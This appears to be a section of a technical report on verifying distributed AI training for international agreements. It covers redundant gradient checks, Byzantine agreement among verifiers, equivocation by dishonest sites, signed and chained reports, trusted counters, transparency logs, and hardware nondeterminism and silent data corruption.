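The direct way to check gradients by vote is to have several sites compute each one. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves that if training must come out exactly as it would have without liars, each gradient needs at least $2f+1$ copies on average, whatever code the machines use to combine their results. Here $f$ is the number of liars, which the paper writes as $s$. With only $2f$ copies, the vote can again split evenly, because $f$ liars can behave just as honest machines would if the gradient had a different value.

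The paper's simplest design puts the machines into groups of $2f+1$. Every machine in a group computes the same gradients and sends their sum to a central server. The server takes the majority value in each group and adds the results. Since honest machines send identical values, a verifier could run the same vote on hashes alone.

Seven sites don't divide into groups of five, so for $f=2$ they would need the paper's cyclic design. The batch is cut into seven shares arranged in a circle. Site 1 computes shares 1 to 5, site 2 computes shares 2 to 6, and so on, so that five sites compute each share. In the original design, each site then sends one weighted combination of its five gradients, and the server uses a Fourier transform to find the sites that sent false results. A verifier with only hashes couldn't do this, because the decoding needs the numbers themselves. Each site could instead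 send a separate hash for each of its shares, and the verifier would count five votes per share. This variant was worked out for this report and is not in the paper.

Either way, each site does five times the work, so only a fifth of the total computation advances the training. Chen and colleagues measured the slowdown on 45 machines, with five of them sending false results and those five chosen again at each step. For an image-recognition network called ResNet-152, computing time per step rose nearly 13-fold, from 1.64 seconds in ordinary training to 20.81 seconds. The whole step took only 2.3 times as long, about 68 seconds against 30, because these machines spent most of their time communicating. Developers of large models work hard to keep their processors busy, so their slowdown would probably be much closer to the theoretical factor of 11.

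For comparison, a step with the geometric median, a robust averaging rule, took about 254 seconds in the same experiment. So redundancy can be a reasonable way to protect a small model on slow machines. But a developer seems very unlikely to accept a fivefold increase in the cost of a frontier run just so a verifier can count matching reports.

### Adding copies only after a mismatch

Most of those copies are wasted if nobody cheats. Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, start with $f+1$ copies, enough to detect any fault. If the copies differ, $f$ more machines compute the disputed gradient. The coordinator then takes the majority of all $2f+1$ copies and excludes the machines that disagreed with it. Each dispute removes at least one faulty machine, so a run can have at most $f$ disputes.

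For $f=2$ this cuts the normal number of copies from five to three. To go lower, Gupta and Vaidya check only some steps. In each step the coordinator decides with probability $q$ whether to check, after the machines have sent their gradients. At least this share of the computation, on average, then advances the training:

$$1 - q\,\frac{2f}{2f+1}.$$

With $f=2$ and $q=5\%$, the share is 96%. If a dishonest machine falsifies its gradient with probability $p$ in each step, its chance of remaining unidentified after $t$ steps is at most $(1-qp)^t$. For a machine that falsifies its gradient in every step, that chance is at most 0.6% after 100 steps. If it does so in only 1% of steps, the chance could be as high as 61% after 1,000 steps but is less than 1% after 10,000.

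The bound gives much weaker assurance against a single false update. If the verifier in the running example had several sites repeat a random 5% of the rounds, site 3's one false update at synchronisation 200 would have had a 95% chance of going undetected. Gupta and Vaidya don't regard this as a problem because, in their setting, training converges from any starting point, so a machine that eventually stops sending false updates does no lasting harm. Convergence doesn't help a verifier who needs to know whether a site spent a particular week on undeclared work.

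They also suggest adjusting $q$ during the run, with more checks while the model's error is high. A verifier would have little reason to follow that rule, since a site may have more to hide late in training, when the model is good. They also suggest giving machines reliability scores and checking them at different rates, which would suit a verifier better. The verifier would then check site 7 more often after synchronisation 500.

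Commitments let the verifier recheck old rounds, an option the original scheme lacks. If every site commits to its inputs and its local update in every round, the verifier can order a repeat of a round months later, as long as the site has kept the data. By then the verifier can't undo the effect of a false update, but it can still find out which site sent it.

### Fewer copies and some work by the coordinator

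A coordinator that can compute a few gradients itself needs fewer copies. The idea goes back to *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (2023). Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues explain the fuller version with a game in *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (2024). Alice, Bob and Carol know the numbers in eight sealed envelopes, but two of the three people are liars. Dan has to find the sum of the numbers. He asks all three about the numbers, picks an envelope they disagree about, and opens it. This exposes at least one liar, so he never needs to open more than two envelopes.

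Now suppose Frank, who is honest, joins the game, and Carol is honest too. At least two players tell the truth, so Dan can dismiss any number that only one player supports. To avoid being dismissed, the liars have to give the same false answer, and then opening a single envelope exposes both.

In training, the numbers are gradients, and opening an envelope means that the coordinator computes one gradient itself. Suppose $f+u$ machines compute each gradient, so that at least $u$ of them are honest. The coordinator discards any value with fewer than $u$ supporters and accepts any value with more than $f$. If neither rule settles the matter, it computes the gradient, which exposes at least $u$ liars. It therefore has to do this at most

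$$\left\lfloor \frac{f}{u} \right\rfloor$$

times, where the brackets mean rounding down. Hofmeister and colleagues proved that no scheme can manage with less when the machines work in groups that each compute the same gradients. For $f=2$, the exact schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | Sites that compute each gradient | Extra work after a mismatch | Share of the sites' work that advances training |
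|---|---|---|---|
| DRACO | 5 | None | 20% |
| Coordinator computes, $u=2$ | 4 | Coordinator computes at most 1 gradient | 25% |
| Coordinator computes, $u=1$ | 3 | Coordinator computes at most 2 gradients | 33% |
| Reactive redundancy, every step | 3 | 2 more sites compute the disputed gradient | 33% |
| Reactive redundancy, 5% of steps | 1, or 3 in a checked step | 2 more sites compute the disputed gradient | At least 96% |

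The coordinator can settle a disagreement with very little computation. Suppose two machines report different sums of the same 10,000 gradients. The coordinator asks both for the sum of the first half, works out which half they disagree about, and repeats the process on that half. After 14 rounds, one gradient remains for the coordinator to compute. In an example with ten lying machines, 11 machines instead of 21 computed each gradient, communication fell by 48%, and the coordinator had to compute at most ten gradients while each machine computed 10,000.

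Seven sites don't divide into equal groups of three or four, but *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments* (2024) extends the method to any arrangement in which every piece of data has the same number of copies, including the circle of shares described above. The extended method needs at most $f$ rounds of questions.

The halving in these gradient-coding schemes works because a gradient over a batch is a sum of independent parts. A site's local update in DiLoCo comes from hundreds of steps, each of which depends on the one before, so the verifier cannot split it this way. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran, 2025) comes closer to what a verifier would need. Its tasks can be any computation, and the coordinator must get every individual result right, not only the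 sum. One local round could be one task, but to compute it locally the verifier would have to repeat all 500 steps, unless it had some way to narrow the dispute to part of the round.

Rajesh and colleagues also reduce communication by having one machine send its full result while the others answer only yes or no. Hashes already give a verifier most of that saving, since each site sends 32 bytes however large the result is. With either method, a site can skip the work, by copying another site's hash or by always answering yes. One remedy, not taken from the paper, is to have each site first commit to its hash together with its name and a secret random number, then reveal the hash only after every site has committed. This doesn't stop sites that agree in advance to share answers, so the verifier has to count those as faulty too.

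### Who can repeat the work

All of these schemes assume that somebody else can have the inputs. In the papers, a central machine hands out the training data and can compute gradients itself, but the verifier in the running example has neither the data nor the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests getting around this by having the operator give the full transcript to a data centre that both sides trust, which then reruns part of the training.

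To repeat site 3's round, other sites need its training data and its local optimizer state, which in DiLoCo is different at every site. Operators B and C are probably competitors of A, and A may be unwilling or legally unable to share its data with them. A's other sites, 1 and 2, could repeat the round without the data leaving the company, but then A would be checking itself. For many runs, the need for this data may be a bigger obstacle than the computation required.

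### Recent schemes and approximate answers

The newest redundant-gradient methods mostly use fewer copies but give only an approximate answer. Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025), in *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, argue that the exact schemes still need too much redundancy. In their method, each device computes gradients on several overlapping parts of the data and sends one combination of them. The overlap makes honest messages more alike, so a robust averaging rule can better limit the influence of dishonest devices.

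*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with the cyclic arrangement. Every device holds all the data. In each step, the server reshuffles the assignments and each device computes gradients for $d$ of the $N$ parts. A larger $d$ reduces the final error but requires more computation.

This helps the developer much more than the verifier. Two honest devices that do overlapping but different parts of the computation send vectors that are close but not equal, so their hashes don't match. All honest messages would match only at $d=N$, when every device repeats the entire computation. Researchers are moving away from the exact duplication that voting on hashes requires.

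Honest sites may report different hashes even when they duplicate the same computation. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022), which also uses voting on replicated gradients, found that honest copies of a gradient were always identical on CPUs. On GPUs they differed by up to about one part in a million, so the software treated gradients as equal if they differed by less than a small tolerance. A vote on ordinary hashes has no such tolerance, so if five honest sites each got slightly different results, the verifier would receive five different hashes with one vote each.

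## Several verifiers and sites that tell them different things

So far, every site has reported to one verifier that everyone trusts. Rival states would probably not agree on such a verifier. Each would want to receive the reports itself, and each might suspect the others of lying about what they had received. Suppose instead that two governments each run a verifier, and every site in the running example sends its weight hash to both.

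A dishonest site can now send one hash to verifier 1 and a different hash to verifier 2. This is equivocation, which *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) describes as "telling different stories to different entities".

For weight hashes, the damage is limited because each verifier needs only three matching hashes and still receives five from honest sites if at most two sites are faulty. But the verifiers may disagree about who is at fault. If site 7 sends the common hash to verifier 1 and a different one to verifier 2, verifier 2 will accuse site 7 while verifier 1 sees nothing wrong, and each government will wonder whether the other is making false claims.

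Equivocation does more harm when a log entry is unique to one site. Suppose verifier 1 checks samples of the training data for banned material, and verifier 2 reruns parts of the training. In round 200, site 3 sends verifier 1 a commitment to harmless data and verifier 2 a commitment to the data it really used. Verifier 1 finds nothing banned and verifier 2 finds that the data produce the declared update, so both are satisfied. A commitment stops a site from later changing what it committed to, but only towards the verifier that holds it. If both verifiers had held the same commitment, at least one of the checks would have failed.

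### Agreeing on a list of hashes

The verifiers need to end up with the same list of reports. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, gave this problem its exact form, which they called interactive consistency. There are $n$ processors, at most $f$ of them faulty, and each holds a private value. They can only send each other messages in pairs. Every honest processor must compute a list with one entry per processor, so that

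1. all honest processors compute exactly the same list, and
2. the entry for each honest processor is that processor's own value.

The entry for a faulty processor can be anything, as long as it is the same on every honest processor's list. The protocol doesn't have to reveal who is faulty. Once the lists are equal, any fixed rule, such as "accept a hash that appears three times", gives every honest processor the same verdict.

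Either the sites or the verifiers can run such a protocol, and the limit on faults applies to whichever group runs it. If the seven sites run it, each site's private value is its weight hash, and all honest sites end up with the same list of seven values. The verifiers take no part in the protocol, but each one asks the sites for the finished list and accepts a version that $f+1$ sites confirm, where $f$ is the maximum number of sites assumed to be faulty.

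If the verifiers run the protocol, a different version of the problem fits better. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. This single-sender problem is usually called Byzantine agreement or Byzantine broadcast. Here the site is the commander and the verifiers are the lieutenants, and they run the protocol seven times, once for each site. Dishonest verifiers now count as faulty parties too, which seems realistic, since a government may well lie to protect its own companies.

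Governments would probably prefer to run the protocol themselves rather than leave it to the companies they are checking. But when there are many governments and few sites, the sites could run it more easily.

### One liar among three parties

Suppose site 7 sends its hash to verifiers 1 and 2, and each verifier then tells the other what it received. One of the three may be lying, and for now nobody signs their messages. Let $x$ and $y$ be two different hashes.

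| Liar | Site 7 sends verifier 1 | Site 7 sends verifier 2 | Verifier 1 claims it received | Verifier 2 claims it received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier 2 | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ | $y$ |
| Site 7 | $x$ | $y$ | $x$ | $y$ |
| Verifier 1 | $y$ | $y$ | $x$ | $y$ |

Verifier 1 receives $x$ from site 7 and $y$ from verifier 2 whether the liar is verifier 2 or site 7. If verifier 2 is the liar, verifier 1 has to record $x$, because the honest site sent $x$. It can't tell the two cases apart, so it also records $x$ when site 7 is the liar. Likewise, verifier 2 receives the same messages whether the liar is verifier 1 or site 7. It has to record $y$ when verifier 1 is the liar, because the honest site sent $y$, so it also records $y$ when site 7 is the liar. So if site 7 lies, the two honest verifiers record different hashes, and no rule for reading the messages can prevent this.

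Pease and colleagues proved that the problem remains unsolvable even if the parties exchange messages forever, because the liar can keep every later message consistent with the false story. Lamport and colleagues give much the same three-party argument as above, but warn readers to distrust it because informal reasoning about this kind of algorithm often goes wrong. They rely on the earlier paper by Pease and colleagues for the rigorous proof.

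The result for three parties extends to larger groups. Suppose six parties had a protocol that tolerated two liars. Three parties could then each act out two of the six. A single liar among the three would control only two of the six roles, which the protocol tolerates, so the three parties would have solved a problem they cannot solve. The same argument rules out any protocol for $3f$ parties or fewer with $f$ liars. Without signatures, agreement therefore needs

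$$n \ge 3f + 1.$$

This many parties are also enough. With site 7 and three verifiers, the site sends its hash to all three, each verifier passes on what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values it now holds. If all three values differ, it records that there was no valid report. If verifier 3 is the liar, verifiers 1 and 2 each hold $x$ twice and one false value, so they record $x$. If site 7 is the liar, all three verifiers are honest, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result. They may still not know who lied. If verifiers 1 and 2 received $x$ and verifier 3 reports $y$, the first two can't tell whether site 7 sent $y$ to verifier 3 or verifier 3 made it up.

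To handle more liars, the verifiers or sites repeat the forwarding for $f+1$ rounds in total. Seven sites, two of them faulty, just meet the bound and need three rounds. Under the procedure in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, spreading one site's hash takes $6 + 6\cdot5 + 6\cdot5\cdot4 = 156$ messages, or 1,092 for all seven hashes. The number of messages grows very fast with $f$, but here the hashes sent total about 35 kilobytes, far less than the traffic of one synchronisation.

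If site 7 and one verifier may lie together, three verifiers aren't enough, because two of the four parties would be liars, but four verifiers are enough. This follows from a version of the problem in Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, in which every participant starts with its own value, and if all start with the same value, that value must be the outcome. The verifiers can use whatever they received from site 7 as their starting values. Site 7 is then not a participant, so the bound applies only to verifiers. If $g$ of the verifiers are dishonest, a total of $3g+1$ verifiers can agree on every site's report, however many sites equivocate.

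Lamport and colleagues showed that approximate agreement requires as many parties as exact agreement. Their example was generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. The same applies to verifiers who only have to agree approximately on how much computing a site used.

### What signatures change

The three-party argument depends on verifier 2 being able to lie about what site 7 sent. In the running example, the sites sign their hashes, so verifier 2 cannot do that. If site 7 signed only $x$, verifier 2 has no signed $y$ to show. If site 7 signed both, the honest verifiers can compare the two signed hashes and use them to prove equivocation to anyone who has site 7's public key.

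For this to work, the signature must cover the name of the run, the synchronisation number and the type of log entry as well as the hash. Otherwise site 7 could claim that the two hashes belonged to different synchronisations. Even then, two conflicting signatures prove only that somebody with site 7's key signed both. After a crash, an honest site may repeat the round from an old saved state, get a slightly different result and sign that too. To avoid such conflicts, sites could keep a record of every hash they have signed and number any second attempt. If verifier 2 is colluding with site 7, it will hide its copy of $y$, but then no honest verifier holds anything except $x$.

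Comparing hashes once is not enough, because a dishonest site can choose when to send its hash. Suppose site 7 and verifier 3 are dishonest, and verifiers 1 and 2 are honest. Each verifier is supposed to forward every signed hash it receives, then record the hash if it has seen exactly one. Site 7 waits until the last round, then sends $x$ only to verifier 1. Verifier 1 records $x$ but has no time to forward it, so verifier 2 records that there was no report.

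Dolev and Strong solved this in 1983. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, describes the idea as making a message's validity depend on when it arrives. A hash that arrives in round $k$ counts only if it carries $k$ different signatures, starting with the sender's. A party that accepts a hash adds its own signature before forwarding it. After $f+1$ rounds, each party records the hash if it has accepted exactly one, and otherwise records that there was no valid report.

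With $f=2$ the protocol takes three rounds. If verifier 3 waits until the last round to send verifier 1 a hash it hasn't seen, the hash needs three signatures. Site 7 and verifier 3 can supply two, so the third has to come from verifier 2. Verifier 2 is honest, so it would have accepted the hash and sent it to everyone when it signed. In general, any $f+1$ signatures include at least one from an honest party. Dishonest parties can supply only $f$ signatures among themselves, so without an honest signature they have to reveal the hash by round $f$, when honest parties still have time to pass it on.

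The protocol works for any number of faulty parties, even a majority. Each party has to forward at most two hashes from each sender, because two different ones already show that the sender equivocated. Dolev and Strong also proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than $f+1$ rounds, whatever messages it uses. (Randomised protocols can finish sooner on average.)

Signatures also help if some verifiers refuse to talk to each other directly. Lamport and colleagues proved that a signed protocol still works as long as a message can get from any honest party to any other through honest ones. Two hostile governments could therefore rely on a neutral third to carry signed hashes between them, but they have no guarantee if every route between them runs through dishonest parties.

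### Verifiers that read the logs later

In Dolev and Strong's protocol, a party knows when a message reached it but can't prove this to somebody who wasn't there, which matters a great deal for logs. Suppose an inspector joins the agreement in June and asks about a synchronisation in March. A dishonest site can hand over a signed hash that it withheld in March, and the inspector can't tell from the message that it is three months late.

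*Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* (Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, 2024) works out how many faulty validators a protocol can tolerate, depending on what its clients do. Validators run the protocol, and clients only want to learn its result. If the sites run the protocol, they are the validators and the verifiers are the clients. The often-quoted tolerance of 99% faulty validators holds only if the clients are always online and also pass messages on. If clients only listen, the protocol can tolerate faults in fewer than half of the validators, even if the clients are always online.

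To illustrate their argument, suppose there are seven sites and a verifier must be able to get a result even if three stay silent. The verifier must then accept a result based on the other four alone. But if those four are dishonest, they can act out two complete, honest-looking histories among themselves and show a different one to each of two verifiers. If the verifiers don't talk to each other, neither will notice. So the sites' protocol can tolerate at most three faulty sites.

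Verifiers who come late but pass on what they receive can do better with a protocol by Sridhar and colleagues, which requires validators that are always online. It never gives two honest clients conflicting results, even if 99% of validators are faulty, though it may stop producing results once half are faulty. Most verifiers would probably accept this trade-off, since a missing result can prompt an inspection, while contradictory lists would leave two governments in dispute. It would still be simpler for every verifier to receive the hashes as they are produced, even if nobody looks at them for weeks.

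### How long to wait

All the protocols described so far need a deadline for each round, and much less is possible without one. Lamport and colleagues state this requirement as the assumption that a party can detect the absence of a message.

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) considers processes that must agree on a single bit when at most one of them crashes and none of them lies. The system is completely asynchronous. Every message eventually arrives, correctly and exactly once, but it can take any length of time, and the processes can run at any speed. They have no synchronised clocks, so they can't use timeouts or tell a crashed process from a slow one. They are also deterministic, meaning that they make no random choices. The paper proves that every protocol that never lets two processes decide differently, and that can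 produce either answer, has a possible run in which no process ever decides. The proof constructs a run in which every message arrives, but in an order that keeps both answers possible.

The theorem doesn't make agreement over the internet impossible, though it is often quoted as if it did. Fischer and colleagues themselves pointed to two ways around it: more realistic assumptions about timing, and protocols that finish only with probability 1. The theorem also doesn't affect a single verifier, who doesn't need to reach agreement with anyone.

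Dwork and colleagues studied systems in between, which they called partially synchronous. In one version there is a limit on how long messages take, but nobody knows what it is. In the other, everyone knows the limit, but it holds only after some unknown moment, such as when someone repairs the network. In both versions, agreement is possible with Byzantine faults if and only if $n \ge 3f+1$, even with signatures. If the faulty parties can only crash, $2f+1$ parties are enough.

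Signatures no longer keep the verifiers' lists the same when the link between the verifiers is very slow. Suppose site 7, in the same three-party example, signs $x$ for verifier 1 and $y$ for verifier 2. Verifier 1 hears nothing from verifier 2. Because verifier 2 may have crashed, verifier 1 can't wait forever and eventually records $x$. Verifier 2 records $y$ for the same reason. When they finally compare signatures, they can prove that site 7 lied, but their lists already differ.

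Dwork and colleagues reject, for their setting, the option of picking a deadline and treating anyone who misses it as faulty. If the deadline is too short, all parties could soon count as faulty, and a protocol guarantees nothing about the decisions of faulty parties. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, add that an attacker could delay honest machines until the others exclude them, which is generally easier than taking the machines over.

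These objections matter much less for training logs. Castro and Liskov wanted to serve files to waiting users, so a deadline had to be short. Verifiers who judge a log days or weeks later can allow a day for each round, and training can continue meanwhile. With $f=2$, Dolev and Strong's protocol would then finish three days after each synchronisation. Many synchronisations could share one exchange if each site put a day's reports under a single Merkle root. An attacker would have to cut off an honest party for a whole day instead of a second, which is hard to do when the message is a 32-byte hash and a signature that somebody could read out over the telephone.

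A state at war might still manage it, so a missing report should probably lead to questions or an inspection before any accusation. The verifiers would also need short deadlines again if they wanted to stop a bad update before the next synchronisation.

### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

When the parties can't rely on deadlines, the standard tool is Castro and Liskov's protocol, PBFT. Suppose the seven sites use it to keep a shared, ordered list of all reports, with $f=2$. One site acts as the primary and the other six as backups.

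1. The primary gives a new report the next free position in the list, say position 40, and announces this to the backups.
2. Each backup that hasn't already accepted a different report for position 40 from this primary tells all the other sites that it accepts this one. A site moves on once it has the announcement and matching messages from $2f = 4$ different backups.
3. It then sends everyone a commit message. Once a site has $2f+1 = 5$ matching commit messages, which can include its own, and has dealt with all earlier positions, it adds the report to its list.

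A dishonest primary could announce different reports for position 40 to different sites. But each version needs the support of five of the seven sites, counting the primary. Any two groups of five share at least three sites, and at most two of those are faulty, so two versions could both get enough support only if an honest site supported both. If the primary seems to have stalled, the sites replace it with the next one, and the third step ensures that the order survives this change.

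Slow messages can delay this protocol but cannot make honest sites' lists contradict each other, so it needs some limit on delays only to keep making progress. In Castro and Liskov's test, a file server built this way was 3% slower than an ordinary one without copies.

Like Schneider's replicated servers, PBFT guarantees that all honest sites store the same reports, but not that the reports are true. Castro and Liskov also assume that machines fail independently, and recommend giving each one different software, passwords and administrators. Operator A's three sites would probably not have such differences. PBFT seems more complicated than necessary for verifiers who can wait a day, and would make more sense in a run where the sites need an agreed record within seconds.

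### Devices that can't sign two stories

Another approach is to make equivocation physically difficult. Chun and colleagues proposed giving each machine a small trusted component with an append-only log, called A2M. The machine can add entries and look them up but can't replace them, and the component links the entries in a hash chain, like a site's training log. If a verifier asks for entry 500, the component signs its answer together with a random number the verifier has just chosen, so the site can't pass off an old answer as a new one. The site could still log a false hash, but it would have to give both verifiers the same one.

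With this component, a modified version of PBFT tolerates faults in just under half of the machines instead of just under a third, so it can handle three faulty sites out of seven instead of two. A file server running on this version was about 4% slower than one running on ordinary PBFT. A simpler modification keeps working with at most two faulty sites out of seven, but its results remain consistent with up to four.

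*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) reduced the trusted part to a device with little more than a key and a counter that never goes down. To send a message, a site gives the device the message's hash and a new counter value. The device signs the hash together with the old and new values and moves the counter up. If the report for synchronisation 500 must move the counter to 500, the site can get only one such signature. The device will also sign without moving the counter, so that others can check its current value. Verifiers must not accept that kind of signature on a report. A site with two devices could equivocate by using both, so the verifiers would have to register one device and one counter for each site.

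Preventing equivocation is not enough on its own to lower the bound from $3f+1$ to $2f+1$, although the papers on A2M and TrInc more or less concluded that equivocation alone explains the gap. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) showed that in an asynchronous system, parties that cannot equivocate still need $3f+1$ for a reliable broadcast, a weaker task than full agreement, unless they also have signatures that a recipient can pass on to others. A dishonest verifier can tell everyone the same lie about what a site sent, which isn't equivocation, and nobody can check the claim without the site's signature. Signatures alone don't lower the bound either, for the reason given above with the slow link. With both non-equivocation and signatures, $2f+1$ parties are enough, and the paper gives a general method for turning a protocol that survives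 $f$ crashes into one that survives $f$ Byzantine faults with the same number of parties.

A TrInc device can sign faster with a secret key that all the devices share, but then only someone with such a device can check the signature. A verifier who may need to convince a court or another government should use the slower public-key mode.

The larger problem is who makes the devices. Chun and colleagues distinguish an owner whose machine has been hacked from a dishonest owner. If the owner is dishonest, everyone has to trust a third party, such as the manufacturer. Rival states may not have a manufacturer they both trust, and the operator would have physical possession of the device for months.

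### Comparing notes, public logs and witnesses

Verifiers who can wait to detect conflicting reports can compare them less often. Chun and colleagues describe a forking attack, in which a dishonest server hides some entries from one client and so maintains two versions of its history. The clients can't discover this unless they compare what they received. But if each site's reports form a hash chain, every link after the first difference also differs. If site 3 had sent the two verifiers different commitments in round 200, they could still discover it after round 500 by comparing a single signed link. They could then find the first round that differs with at most nine more comparisons, halving the range each time.

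Chained reports don't prevent a site from equivocating, and the verifiers may act on different information for a while. But to avoid being caught, the site would have to keep them from ever comparing links. If they do compare, they will have signed proof that it equivocated. For the running example, chained reports and a weekly comparison are probably sufficient, and they need no special hardware or agreement protocol.

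Comparing hashes in pairs becomes awkward when there are many verifiers, or when members of the public want to check too. A transparency log replaces these comparisons with one public list. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. The log's operator puts all entries into a Merkle tree and regularly publishes a signed root. Anyone can ask for a short proof that the tree contains a particular entry, or that today's tree only adds entries to yesterday's. Maniatis and Baker's *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* describes a related structure for machines that may distrust each other, in which published digests commit to both the contents and the order of a sequence. For training, the entries would be the sites' signed hashes. These wouldn't reveal the weights, but they would show the public when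 each site synchronised, which operators may want to hide.

Whoever runs the log could equivocate as well, by showing different roots to different readers. Independent witnesses guard against this. Each witness remembers the last root it signed, and it signs a new one only after checking that the new tree extends the old one. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. With $w$ witnesses and a requirement of $q$ signatures, two conflicting roots can both pass only if at least $2q-w$ witnesses sign both, so the log is safe as long as fewer than that are dishonest. If there are seven witnesses and readers require five signatures, the log tolerates two dishonest witnesses, and two silent ones can't block it. If readers require all seven signatures, one honest witness is enough for safety, but any single witness can block the log. (This calculation was made for this report.)

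Readers and witnesses can also gossip, passing on the signed roots they have seen so that conflicting ones eventually reach somebody honest. Levin and colleagues compare two earlier systems that work similarly. In PeerReview, witnesses collect a tamper-evident record of all the messages a machine sends and later check it against a correct copy of the program, which detects faults but doesn't prevent them. In Nysiad, a group of guards runs copies of the machine's program and gossips to agree on what it sent before anyone acts on it. In both, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of witnesses, which hardly matters for a handful of witnesses and 32-byte hashes. Rerunning the program for a large training run would take too much compute for the witnesses, so only the comparison of records is practical there.

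The table lists how many parties each setting requires. Except in the last row, a party is any site or verifier that runs the protocol.

| Setting | Parties needed for $f$ faulty ones | Faulty parties tolerated out of seven | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines, no signatures | $3f+1$ | 2 | Messages arrive on time, and recipients know who sent them |
| Deadlines and signatures, everyone online | Any number above $f$ | Any number | Everyone listens and forwards for $f+1$ rounds |
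| Deadlines and signatures, with outside readers who only listen | $2f+1$ | 3 | Most of those who run the protocol are honest |
| Delays with an unknown limit, or a limit that holds only eventually | $3f+1$, with or without signatures | 2 | The network eventually works well enough |
| The same delays, with signatures and trusted counters | $2f+1$ | 3 | Nobody can break or copy the devices |
| No limit on delays, no clocks, no randomness | No number is enough, even for one crash | 0 | None about timing, except that messages arrive eventually |
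| Chained, signed reports that recipients compare later | Two honest recipients | Any number of sites | The recipients do compare, and detection after the event is enough |

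## When honest sites report different hashes

Signed, chained reports can prove that a site sent two verifiers different hashes, but they don't show why site 7's hash differed from the other six at synchronisation 500. On real hardware, honest sites sometimes get different bits from the same computation, though we have assumed in every vote so far that their bits match exactly.

Honest sites can report different hashes because of numerical nondeterminism, when two healthy machines do the same calculation in a different order and round differently. Other causes are silent data corruption, when faulty hardware returns a wrong number without raising an error, and ordinary software bugs. A dishonest site can produce a mismatch that looks the same as any of these.

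### Why the order of addition matters

Computers do most training arithmetic in floating point, which rounds each result to a fixed number of significant digits. A machine that is working correctly can therefore get different sums from the same numbers if it adds them in a different order. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Going from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

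The same happens with 32-bit numbers. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. Adding them in that order gives the closest 32-bit number to 0.2. Adding 0.2 before −0.1 gives the next 32-bit number up, which is about 0.000000015 larger. The results differ only in their last two bits, 01 and 10, but that changes the whole SHA-256 hash.

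A GPU, the type of processor that does most AI training, splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. Types of GPU differ in their number of computing units and amount of fast memory, so software divides the work differently on each. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same network on three types of GPU with the same software, random seed and data order, and with every deterministic setting switched on. Each type reproduced its own result exactly, but each produced a different trained network from the other two.

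The order of addition can change even between identical GPUs. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of faulty GPUs at ByteDance, describes how a failed network card can make the communication software switch to another way of combining gradients, which changes the order. The study also found that moving a training job from 64 to 128 GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did.

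The weight hashes in the running example should avoid most of this problem. In a ring all-reduce, one site finishes the sum for each slice and passes the result around, so all seven sites receive the same bits regardless of the order of addition. They then apply the average weight by weight, which leaves little room for reordering. This is an inference from how the exchange works, and the order would matter if each site instead collected all seven updates and added them up itself. Nondeterminism is a much bigger problem when one site repeats another's local round, because 500 training steps contain a very large number of long sums.

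### How often chips silently fail

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that a detection system found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, or about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since other checks found one more faulty GPU and there may be others that went undetected.

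Older figures are similar in magnitude. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one event every week or two for Gemini. Meta's figures work out to one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), which draws on data from Google's fleet, estimates that about one chip in a thousand can cause silent corruption.

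These faults are hard to reproduce. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. Another GPU passed every test after a reboot and failed again a month later. When the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied repeated the computation that had exposed them, some gave a wrong result every time and others about once in 100 million attempts. Testing GPUs before installation doesn't solve the problem, because about 40% of the faults appeared around a year after the GPUs went into service.

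A verifier can't reliably tell the cause of an error from its size. One faulty GPU returned values near zero, values with the wrong sign, or infinity. Another returned values that were off by less than 0.001, an error a verifier could easily mistake for a rounding difference.

### False alarms over a whole run

Suppose each honest report has a probability $p = 0.0001$ of being wrong, independently of the others. Seven sites send 7,000 reports over 1,000 synchronisations, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

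$$1-(1-0.0001)^{7000} \approx 50\%.$$

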